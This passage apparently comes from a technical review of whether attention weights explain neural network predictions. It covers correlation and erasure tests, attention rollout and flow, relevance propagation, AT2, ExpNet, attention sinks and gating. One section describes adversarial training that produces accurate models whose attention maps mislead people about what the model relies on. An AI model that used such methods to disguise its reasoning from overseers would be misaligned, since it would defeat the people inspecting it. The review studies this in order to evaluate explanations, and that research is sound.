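The outcome depended heavily on the encoder. Labels changed much sooner when each vector contained information only from a word and its two neighbours on either side. With no encoder, they changed even sooner, and the attention order did at least as well as the gradient order. This fits the similar-states explanation and Jain and Wallace's result for networks that do not mix words. The more readable design was less accurate, though. Removing the recurrent encoder from the flat network lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points, depending on the collection.

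### Must an explanation be the only one?

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but made two main objections to the search for alternative weights.

One objection is that attention weights are computed by a component trained together with the rest of the network, and Jain and Wallace bypassed that component. They also chose new weights separately for each text, which gave them enormous freedom in their search. They never showed that a single trained network could produce such weights across a whole collection, and had conceded that the attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

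The other objection is that people use attention as *an* explanation, and a second explanation does not make the first false. For example, a review can contain two reasons that are each sufficient for its label. Jain and Wallace had also considered this objection and answered that a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons.

This reply works for a review that contains both "superb" and "wonderful". It is weaker for "waste" and "was", because "was" is not a good reason to call a film bad. If the encoder has spread the evidence from "waste" across its vectors, both maps may correctly show which vectors could support the prediction, even though the second highlights the wrong word. Much of the dispute depends on whether the map is supposed to explain how the model uses vectors or how it uses words, and people who look at a highlighted text usually want to know about the words.

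### Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter repeated the classification tasks with the same kind of recurrent network. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases it finds.

Wiegreffe and Pinter began by training networks in which every word had the same weight. On two news tasks, this lowered F1 only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks, because attention that a network does not need cannot explain much about the network. One of these tasks, classifying texts as hockey or baseball, had given Jain and Wallace their lowest correlations.

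Next they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting numbers, to find out how much attention varies without any interference. The attention weights stayed fairly similar across networks on single sentences from film reviews, but varied widely on the notes of patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable. The weights probably varied so much because no particular word shows the absence of diabetes, while softmax still has to distribute a total weight of 1 over the note.

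Their third test used the recurrent network's attention weights in a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights pick out informative words, they should help the simpler network too.

| Task | Recurrent network, learned weights | Recurrent network, equal weights | Word-by-word network, equal weights | Word-by-word network, recurrent network's weights | Word-by-word network, adversary's weights |
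|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The recurrent network's attention weights improved the word-by-word network's predictions on all four tasks, and by a wide margin on the diabetes task. They also worked better than the weights the word-by-word network learned itself. So the recurrent network's attention is far from arbitrary, and it tends to fall on words that are informative on their own.

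The last column comes from their fourth test, which meets their own demand for a trainable alternative. They trained a second network, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of the first while using different attention. For each text, training minimizes

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where a is the adversary and b the original network. The first term is the total variation distance between their predictions, which for two labels is simply the difference in probability. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their attention weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

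On film reviews, one such adversary had an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.615 from the original attention, not far below the maximum of 0.69, and an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original. On diabetes, an adversary with a divergence of 0.409 matched the original's F1 of 0.775, but one with a divergence of 0.646 scored 0.690, lower than a model with equal attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention is easy to manipulate on most of these tasks, but much less easy than Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search had suggested.

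The word-by-word network usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights. On film reviews, its F1 was 0.700, much worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter treat this as evidence against considering the adversary's attention an equally good explanation. Anaemia was an exception, partly because the adversary's attention stayed closer to the original there.

The guide test may be weak evidence about faithfulness. The adversary's encoder may have moved the evidence to the unusual positions that the adversary weights heavily, and the word-by-word network cannot use that encoder. The adversary's weights could therefore describe its own reading accurately and still fail as a guide. The original network's weights may also help another network because they fall on sensible words, whether or not the original relied on those words.

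Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on the kind of explanation people want, plausible or faithful. They also concluded that the adversarial models should make anyone looking for a single faithful explanation cautious. The training procedure in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) produced accurate models whose attention weights mislead people about what information the models use.

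### Which claims each kind of test can settle

People on both sides wrote about whether attention "is explanation", but their experiments answer narrower questions.

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with other rankings | Whether attention can stand in for gradients or leave-one-out | Which ranking is right when they disagree |
| New weights in a trained network | Whether this output depended on these particular weights | Whether any trained network would produce the new weights |
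| Equal weights, with retraining | Whether learned weights improve accuracy on the task | What a network that has learned its weights relies on |
| Weights as guides for a simpler network | Whether the weights fall on informative words | Whether the original network used those words |
| Trained adversary | Whether the task and design force attention into one pattern | Whether the attention of a given network is faithful |
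| Erasure in order of size | Whether the highly weighted vectors affect this decision | Which words those vectors represent, if the encoder mixes them |

The result from the trained adversary is the easiest to over-interpret. It proves that an accurate network can have a misleading attention map, which matters to anyone relying on a network that someone else trained. But it does not show that other networks' attention weights are misleading.

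Whether attention weights explain a prediction also depends on the task. Ras and colleagues describe experiments by Vashishth and colleagues, who found that attention over a single text works as a gate, letting more or less of each vector through, and that its weights are not interpretable. In other settings, they found weights that agree with other measures. The 2019 experiments mostly used single texts and one attention layer, so they provide little evidence about translation, or about transformers, where researchers have to combine weights across layers. Kadem and Zheng conclude that attention maps are useful for forming hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening in the network.

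### Erasure tests on two recent models

In two recent networks, each vector that enters attention represents one identifiable input, which avoids the mixing that caused problems in 2019. The networks' designers tested the attention weights by erasure.

In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) forecast medical measurements such as lactate and heart rate, which hospital staff take at irregular intervals. For each variable, their network keeps the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. It uses one attention computation to mix the latest values of all the variables and another to mix their slopes, then adds both results to the latest value of the variable it is forecasting.

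Joshi and Hauskrecht erased the three largest weights for each forecast, rescaled the others and measured the mean squared error on patient records with 37 variables. The error rose by 0.0417 from about 0.0023, or nearly twentyfold. Erasing the three smallest weights changed it by about 0.00001. They conclude that the weights are faithful.

The first number is good evidence that the highly weighted variables matter to this network, which was often not true of the highly weighted sentences in Serrano and Smith's classifiers. The second is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the smallest weights are close to zero, erasing those variables barely changes the weighted sum, whatever their vectors contain. Joshi and Hauskrecht did not erase randomly chosen variables for comparison or try another way of ranking the variables, so the test does not show that attention finds the *most* important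 ones.

Some of the loss of accuracy may also come from the erasure itself. The resulting error of about 0.044 is four times that of the least accurate rival network in the comparison, which suggests that the altered weights put the network in a state that did not occur in training. In one forecast for a patient with very high lactate, the three largest weights were 0.22 on bicarbonate, 0.17 on lactate and 0.11 on breathing rate. Erasing those three would nearly double every other weight.

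Joshi and Hauskrecht explain the weights in that forecast by the patient's condition, noting for example that bicarbonate buffers the acid that builds up with lactate. Their formulas do not support such a specific reading. The query depends only on which variable the network is forecasting, and the keys depend only on the time since each measurement and whether it exists. The measured values enter only through the vectors that the weights multiply. A healthy patient who had the same variables measured at the same times would therefore get the same weights. The weights can show which variables the network uses to forecast lactate, but not that it responded to this patient's dangerous level.

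In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a network that predicts which laws apply to a court case. It encodes each sentence of the case description separately and ignores sentence order. Each law has its own three attention heads, with queries computed from the text of the law. The explanation consists of the sentence with the highest weight in each head, so it contains at most three sentences. For the Indian law against cruelty to a wife by her husband or his relatives, the explanation in one case was two sentences about a man who harassed and beat his wife over her dowry.

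Pawar and colleagues removed these explanation sentences and checked whether the network still predicted the law. They also ran the network on the explanation sentences alone. They ran both tests on Indian criminal cases and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

| Cases | Predictions tested | Prediction lost without the sentences | Prediction kept with only the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
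| Indian criminal cases | 59,087 | 43.0% | 70.9% |
| European human rights cases | 1,657 | 12.2% | 90.2% |

The Indian test cases average 57 sentences, so losing 43 percent of predictions after removing at most three is a substantial effect. In the European cases, the sentences were usually enough for the prediction but seldom necessary. Pawar and colleagues attribute this to longer, repetitive descriptions, which would produce this pattern.

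The figure of 90.2 percent is harder to interpret. The network chooses among only ten articles of the European Convention, and its training gave three times as much weight to examples where an article applied, which encourages it to predict that one does. It might make many of the same predictions from any few sentences of the same case. Running the test with randomly chosen sentences would have shown how much the result depends on attention, but Pawar and colleagues did not do this.

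## How can attention be traced through many layers?

Unlike the two networks just described, a transformer mixes information across tokens in every layer, so each vector that its later layers weigh combines several inputs.

To measure how much this matters, Abnar and Zuidema (2020, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*) trained a transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The network was right 96 percent of the time. It predicts from the final vector of one extra token, the classification token, so the obvious attention map shows the weights from that token in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

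They compared such maps with a deletion measure called blank-out, which replaces each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and records the change in the probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between attention weights and blank-out scores, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly below zero in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer the weights were almost uniform. The vectors in those layers may all carry similar information, so it would make little difference which of them the classification token attends to.

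Mixing is one problem, and another is that averaging across heads hides the differences between them. Attention weights also leave out what a token carries forward along the residual path, which adds each layer's input to the output of attention.

### Weighing each value by its size

A token with a small attention weight can still pass on more than one with a large weight if its value is long enough. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product of weight and size instead of the weight alone. They write the output of one head for token i as

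$$y_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

where W^V and the constant b^V turn a token's vector into its value, and W^O converts the head's result back into the form that the rest of the layer uses. The contribution of token j is the length of the vector α_ij f(x_j). To cover all the heads in a layer, they first add up the vectors that the heads take from token j and then measure the length, so that contributions pointing in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the network.

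They applied this to BERT, a widely used transformer for encoding text, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts very large weights on the separator token, a marker that ends each piece of text. A token like this, which draws a large share of attention whatever the text is about, is called an attention sink. An earlier study had found that changing the separator's weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. The lengths of the vectors f(x) explain why. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words, so the separator's large weights tend to fall on short vectors and contribute little to the output. BERT also has shorter vectors for common words than for rare ones, a difference that does not show up in the weights.

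The second experiment tested word alignment, the original use of attention maps. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer to translate German into English. They matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest contribution, then compared the matches with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent with weights and 25.0 percent with contributions. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4 and 21.0 percent.

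The choice of layer mattered far more than the correction. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were 68.5 and 60.4 percent. The best layer was the second, where attention matched the English word the decoder had just received rather than the one it was about to produce. Pairing the weights with the word about to be produced, as in the grids of Bahdanau and colleagues, gave an error rate of 41.4 percent at best, even with contributions. So someone who plots the wrong layer or is off by one word could conclude that the network has no clear alignment when it has a good one.

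A vector's length doesn't show its direction, so a long vector may make the answer less likely. Later layers may also not use it. The correction applies to one layer at a time, so it doesn't show which input words contributed to a vector in layer 10.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

To follow information down to the input words, Abnar and Zuidema combine the weights of all the layers. They begin with the residual path. If W is the grid of attention weights in a layer, averaged over its heads, and V holds the vectors that enter it, then the vectors that leave it are roughly V + WV, or (W + I)V, where I is the identity matrix. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so they halve it:

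$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the top layer to the bottom. Each entry in the result is the sum of the strengths of all the paths from an output position to an input token. A path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Take two tokens and two layers, and suppose the first token attends only to itself. The second token's attention weights are (0.4, 0.6) in the first layer and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. Averaging each row with the identity gives (0.2, 0.8) and (0.25, 0.75), and the product is

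$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.40&0.60\end{pmatrix}$$

The second token's final vector therefore gets a share of 0.40 from the first token. Of this, 0.25 arrives directly in the second layer, and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 had already entered the second token's vector in the first layer. Judged by the last layer's weights alone, the split would have looked even.

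Multiplying the raw weights without the identity would give (0.70, 0.30), which reverses the ranking of the two tokens. The result depends heavily on assuming, without measurement, that the residual path carries exactly half of the information in every layer. This assumption treats the incoming vector and the output of attention as equally important, although in a given layer one may be much longer than the other.

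Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. It computes the largest amount that could flow from an output position to one input token, so the narrowest pipe limits each path. In the example, the first token can receive 0.25 along one path and 0.2 along the other, for a total of 0.45. The second can receive 0.75. These totals sum to 1.2 because the method computes each token's flow separately. Flow also requires a lot of computation. By Abnar and Zuidema's estimate, doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

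Both methods agreed with blank-out much better than the last layer's raw weights did.

| Comparison, up to the last layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb task, with blank-out | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb task, with gradients | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Film-review sentences, with gradients | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Raw weights in the first layer reached 0.69, which makes the first row less impressive, although a user would not have known in advance to choose that layer. The network in the last row is a smaller version of BERT, and for it all three methods are close to useless as a substitute for gradients. The good results come from one small network on a task where one noun usually determines the answer.

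One theoretical argument for flow involves the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players. Many explanation methods use it to divide a prediction among words. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows are Shapley values and raw attention weights can't be. But a Shapley value describes the model only as far as the payoff being divided does. Eggen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which divides a quantity built from attention weights and gradients.

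Rollout and flow both ignore the sizes of the values and what the feed-forward layers do. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses words such as "influence" to refer only to what the rollout matrix encodes, not to how the network's vectors change. Rollout also gives the same map whichever answer someone wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) says rollout reflects a transformer's internal routing more closely than gradient-based methods do, but notes that it estimates what reaches the classification token regardless of which class scores highest.

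Abnar and Zuidema pointed out a further problem with models that generate text. In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself, as in the worked example. Suppose the second token splits its attention equally between itself and the first token in every layer. Each layer then reduces the second token's share to 75 percent of what it was, and after 12 layers rollout assigns 97 percent to the first token, even though the split was equal in every layer. Abnar and Zuidema tested only networks without this restriction and advised correcting for it before applying either method to a text generator.

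### Relevance propagation through the whole network

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from one output, such as the score for "dog". It divides that score among the numbers in the layer below, then keeps dividing the shares layer by layer down to the input. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains, the shares in each layer are supposed to add up to the original score. The method is older than the transformer, and early versions for transformers covered the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward ones.

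For an ordinary layer, each input's share of a neuron's relevance is proportional to what it added to the neuron's output. Suppose a neuron multiplies the inputs 3 and 2 by the parameters 2 and −1 and adds the results, so its output is 6 − 2 = 4. If the neuron's relevance is 4, the first input gets 6 and the second, which lowered the output, gets −2.

Relevance is harder to divide up in attention because attention multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input, a weight and a value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between the two. If a weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 5 and the product has a relevance of 3, each factor gets 1.5. The value's half goes back to the content of the token it came from, and the weight's half goes back through softmax to the query and key that produced the weight.

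This second route lets AttnLRP give a token credit for attracting attention as well as for the information it passed on. An earlier propagation method by Ali and colleagues treated the attention weights as constants. The contributions in RETAIN, the heart failure model, have the same limitation and are exact only if the weights stay fixed.

Softmax needs its own rule. If s_i is the attention weight that softmax computes from the score x_i, and R_i is the relevance that arrives at that weight, the score receives

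$$x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Big)$$

For the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first weight receives a relevance of 1 and the others receive none, the scores receive about 0.67, −0.24 and 0. The second score's relevance is negative because the weights have a fixed total, so raising that score lowers the first weight. More than half of the relevance does not reach the scores. Achtibat and colleagues assign it to a constant term. They reason that softmax produces equal weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output does not come from the scores.

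The rule is reasonable, but it isn't the only possible one. Adding 1 to all three scores would leave the attention weights unchanged but would change the relevance the scores receive to about 1.00, −0.49 and −0.09. A relevance map therefore depends on how the method's designers chose to share out credit as well as on the network's numbers, and those choices need testing.

Achtibat and colleagues tested their method with a two-sided version of the deletion test. They replaced the inputs it ranked most relevant first and recorded how the model's confidence in its prediction changed, then repeated this starting with the least relevant inputs. The score is the area between the two curves, which is large for a good ranking and about zero for a random one.

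| Method | Images, vision transformer | Film reviews, LLaMA 2-7b | Next word in Wikipedia, LLaMA 2-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Propagation with constant attention weights | 6.06 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Rollout scores below random on LLaMA 2-7b, which fits Abnar and Zuidema's warning about text generators. Weighting the attention by gradients ties the map to a particular output and helps a lot. On images, AttnLRP is barely better than the version with constant attention weights when both use the same rule for suppressing noise. That rule has a setting that people must tune for the model. AttnLRP's extra route through softmax seems to matter more for text.

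AttnLRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, however long the text is, while removing tokens one at a time requires running the model once per token. It also assigns relevance to neurons inside the network, and researchers can check these assignments by changing those neurons' activity. Achtibat and colleagues gave a small language model a sentence about where ice bears live, which it completed with "Arctic". AttnLRP singled out a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched that neuron off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store.

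Since then, *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) has built relevance propagation on the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients, so users don't have to rebuild the method for every new model design. But hand-written rules may not be the best way to find important parts. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) trained a ranking of a model's internal components by swapping in values from a different input and observing the output. On a benchmark for locating the components that a task depends on, their ranking beat AttnLRP and every other method they tested. The benchmark covers components such as heads and feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show which method best ranks the words of a text.

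### AT2 and learning which heads to trust

The methods so far either average the heads or apply the same rules to all of them. AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, learns how much each head's weights should count. In their example, the model Phi-3.5-mini was given a report on an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. As the model wrote its answer, one head in layer 19 gave high weights to "27", "21" and "25", the lengths of Rackers' three field goals, while two other heads gave high weights to apparently unrelated words.

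AT2 divides the text into sources, which may be tokens, sentences or whole passages. For a source s, let a_ℓh(s) be the total weight that head h in layer ℓ puts on it, averaged over the tokens of the response. The score of the source is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

with one learned coefficient θ_ℓh for each head. Suppose there are two heads, and their weights are 0.1 and 0.7 on source A, and 0.4 and 0.1 on source B. The average puts A ahead, by 0.40 to 0.25. If the coefficients are 2 and 0, because the second head's weights have nothing to do with the response, B leads by 0.8 to 0.2.

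The coefficients come from ablations, experiments that hide parts of the text from the model:

1. Take a training example and hide each source with a probability of one half, by blocking attention to its tokens in every layer and head.
2. Measure the probability that the model now gives to its original response.
3. Predict the effect of the ablation by adding up the scores of the sources that remain.
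4. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured results.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the coefficients using 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 runs of the model. The coefficients then stay fixed, so a new response needs no ablations.

They tested AT2 on two models that answer questions or summarize from a supplied text, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also tested it on a reasoning model, to find which parts of its written "thoughts" influenced its final response. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much the response's probability fell. The other removed random sets of sources and measured how well the scores predicted the effects. The main competitor fits a separate set of scores to every response, using 32 to 256 new ablations each time.

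AT2 performed about as well as that competitor did with many ablations, and consistently better than averaging the heads or using gradients. Averaging did quite badly on Phi-3.5-mini, where AT2 still worked, so that model's attention weights held useful information that was lost in the average. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task itself. The location of the useful heads varied by model, with the largest coefficients concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

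AT2 scored a response in less than half the time of one run of the model, even when the software had not stored the attention weights and had to recompute them. The competing method needs at least 32 runs for similar quality. But training AT2 takes as much computation as 32 ablations on each of 2,000 responses, so it saves computation overall only after about 2,000 responses.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten texts. Each question in the HotpotQA collection requires facts from two passages, which the model receives among several distracting ones. It answers much better when given only those two. The researchers had the model answer once, kept the passages with the highest AT2 scores, and had it answer again. Across 4,000 questions, the second answers were better than those from the full text and those from texts pruned by average attention or by the competitor with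 32 ablations. This is good evidence that the scores are useful but weaker evidence that they are faithful, because a method that only recognized relevant passages would also improve the answers, even if the model had not relied on those passages the first time.

AT2 scores each source separately and adds the scores, so it misses interactions, such as two sentences that matter only together. The attention weights also help produce the probabilities of all possible next words, not just the one the model writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 and then writes "cat", some of the weights probably fall on tokens that favoured "dog". The deletion tests resemble the ablations that trained the coefficients, so AT2's success shows that it predicts the effects of this kind of removal on new texts, but not that it explains how the model arrived at its response.

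### ExpNet and matching the words that people mark

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, also trains a model to interpret attention weights, but with a different target. For each token, ExpNet takes 24 attention weights from the last layer of a frozen BERT model. These are the weights from the classification token to that token, and from that token to the classification token, in each of the 12 heads. A small network with 16 hidden units turns them into a probability that the token is important.

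A word is "important" here if a person would mark it as a reason for the label. The training data come from three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting ungrammatical sentences and recognizing hate speech. People marked the hate speech examples. For the other two tasks, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked most of the training examples, and people marked the test examples. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two tasks at a time, tested it on the third, and used F1 to measure its agreement with the human marks.

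| Test task | Random marking | Best of the other methods | ExpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.258 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Ungrammatical sentences | 0.387 | 0.356 | 0.468 |
| Hate speech | 0.293 | 0.396 | 0.473 |

ExpNet has the highest F1 on all three tasks, and its success on tasks it never trained on suggests that the last layer's weights hold some general information about which words people find important. The result for ungrammatical sentences is uncertain, because random marking beat every established method on that task and the lower end of ExpNet's 95 percent confidence interval is 0.389, almost exactly the random score. The comparison also favours ExpNet, which could vary the number of tokens it marked, while the established methods had to mark a fixed number in every text. On a measure that depends only on how the tokens are ranked, some gradient-based methods did slightly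 better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

All of these scores measure plausibility. Mihaila prefers it to the deletion test because that test has trouble with unnatural inputs and redundant words, but agreement with people can't replace the missing test. Suppose BERT labels a review as negative because of the word "was". People would not mark "was", so training pushes ExpNet to leave it out, and the better ExpNet gets at its task, the less likely its explanations are to reveal this kind of mistake. Mihaila also trained ExpNet only on examples that BERT had classified correctly, so it is a doubtful guide to BERT's errors.

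### Whether the result is still the network's own report

Ras and colleagues classed attention as an intrinsic method because the network computes the weights while producing its answer. But Kadem and Zheng classed even a plain attention map as a post-hoc explanation, because someone extracts it from a model that is already trained.

Tracing attention through many layers makes the result more of a post-hoc explanation, to a degree that depends on the method. The contributions measured by Kobayashi and colleagues stay close to the network's computation because they are the lengths of vectors that the network actually adds together. Rollout uses an assumption about the residual path to produce a matrix that the network never computes. AttnLRP uses every part of the network but adds rules for dividing credit. In all three methods, the raw numbers can accurately be called the network's own report,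 but using that term for the final map somewhat overstates the network's part in it.

AT2 is more like a thermometer, which has to be calibrated against known temperatures before the height of its liquid can be read as a temperature. The attention weights come from the new response, but earlier ablations determine how to read them. The calibrated reading can still count as a report, but it is a prediction of what an ablation would show, and the calibration may not hold for a response unlike the training examples. Running ablations on the response itself would avoid that risk, but the result would be an experiment on the network, not a report from it.

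ExpNet also starts from attention weights, but its calibration is a problem because its training targets are human marks, which do not depend on what the network used. If two versions of BERT gave the same labels but relied on different words, ExpNet's targets would be identical for both, whereas AT2's would differ because ablations would give different results.

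## Why does attention gather on inputs the network hardly uses?

Attention weights go largely to tokens that contribute little, and every method for tracing attention has to deal with this. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention goes to the first token in a language model with 15 billion parameters. The share averaged 46.7 percent across the layers and was 83 percent in one layer. The first token is the usual attention sink in models that generate text, and the separator token is the usual one in BERT.

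### Weight with nowhere useful to go

A head's weights have to sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. If the head then spread its weight over ordinary words, it would add an irrelevant mixture of their values to the vector it is updating. Trained networks avoid this by putting most of the weight on a token whose value is close to zero.

Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.90 and two words weights of 0.06 and 0.04. The first token's value vector has a length of 0.02 and the words' value vectors each have a length of 1, so the three contributions have lengths of 0.018, 0.06 and 0.04. Without the first token, the words would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and contribute ten times as much, so the first token acts as a sink that reduces the head's output to about a tenth of its strength.

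A map of this head gives 90 percent of the attention to a token that supplies about 15 percent of the combined length of the contributions, so it is badly wrong as a record of use. But a reader can still infer from the large weight that the head did very little at this step. Cropping out the sink and rescaling the remaining weights to 0.6 and 0.4 would hide this and make the head look much more active than it was.

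### Why the first token becomes the sink

In a text generator the first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layers process it in much the same way in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that one or two early feed-forward layers in Llama and Qwen models then add enormous numbers to a few components of the token's vector. Before each attention step the network rescales every vector to a standard size, which shrinks this vector's other components to almost nothing. The rescaled vector is therefore nearly the same whatever the token is, and so is its key, which heads can learn to match by default. In all seven models they examined, more than 98 percent of the vocabulary produced the enormous numbers when placed first.

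The enormous numbers are not essential to the sink, though. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters and measured the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads that put more than a set amount of attention on the sink. An extra rescaling step cut the largest number from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio fell only from 46.0 to 44.7 percent.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found another way that sinks form in this older model. A learned constant in the queries matches a signal that marks the first position. When they replaced that signal with the one for the second position, attention to the first token fell from 56 to 2 percent. Blanking out the word itself made no difference. Other models form sinks without these components, so a fix that works in one design may fail in another.

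Training also affects the strength of the sink. When Sun and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions of each text out of the training objective, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent and the model predicted text as well as before. They think sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained networks of about a million parameters to find a fact in a sequence. Networks that also had to predict every next token put 31.6 percent of their attention on the first token, compared with 4.9 percent for networks trained only on the final answer. Both kinds answered about a third of the questions correctly. The 31.6 percent figure is uncertain, because three runs that differed only in their random starting values gave 9, 41 and 46 percent.

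### Giving each head a gate

If a sink is a way to turn a head down, a network with a more direct way to do this should not need one. Qiu and colleagues added a gate after each head has mixed the values and before the network combines the heads:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Y is the head's output, X is the query token's vector, and W_θ is a learned matrix. The function σ turns each result into a number between 0 and 1, which multiplies one component of the output. The gate can therefore close when the head's output isn't useful for the current token.

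With this gate, attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent. The model also predicted text slightly better and took less than 2 percent longer to run. Qiu and colleagues compared this gate with others, and Sun and colleagues later tried several of the same kinds in their own models.

| Gate | First-token attention, Qiu and colleagues | Sink ratio, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
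| None | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| One for each component of each head's output | 4.8% | 4.5% |
| One for each head | 7.3% | 6.4% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| Same setting for every input | 36.4% | 41.3–44.3% |
| On the values, before mixing | 29.7% | not tested |

The columns use different measures, so the closeness of the figures is partly coincidence, but the order is the same. A gate removes the sink only if it can respond to the current token, treat each head separately, and close. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could not close, the first token still received 45.1 percent of the attention. Sun and colleagues conclude that a network uses a sink as an improvised gate and stops using it once it has a real one.

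Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, explains why a gate on the values does so much less. Such a gate depends only on the token being read, so it can block a noisy value but can't respond to a query that has found no match. Wang also tested the method used in gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, which adds a learned number b to the softmax of each head:

$$a_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

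Here s_ij is the score that query i gives to token j. The extra term acts like a token whose value is zero, so the weights on the real tokens no longer have to sum to 1. With b = 3, scores of 2, 1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the other 0.64 goes to the extra term, which adds nothing to the output. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce weights that total less than 0.0001, although ordinary softmax would give both sets of scores the same weights. A log of the weights from such a model therefore shows whether any token matched the query well.

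Gated models are harder to interpret in one respect, because a plain attention map leaves out the gates. A weight of 0.6 on a word means little if the head's gate is set to 0.02. Qiu and colleagues trained a model with one gate for each component of each head's output, and the average gate setting was 0.116.

Many recent models still have sinks. In seven of the models in the vision-language study described below, including versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, one text token receives 49 to 77 percent of the attention from the question. Much less is known about sinks in Kimi K3, which has a million-token window. It uses ordinary attention, with gates, in only 24 of its 93 layers, and the rest use a method that needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory. Rizwan and colleagues point out that its technical report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements. Their own miniature versions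 can't substitute for those measurements, because adding a gate lowered first-token attention from 31.6 to 26.1 percent, well within the variation between runs, and the gates were still mostly open after the short training.

### Sinks among the patches of an image

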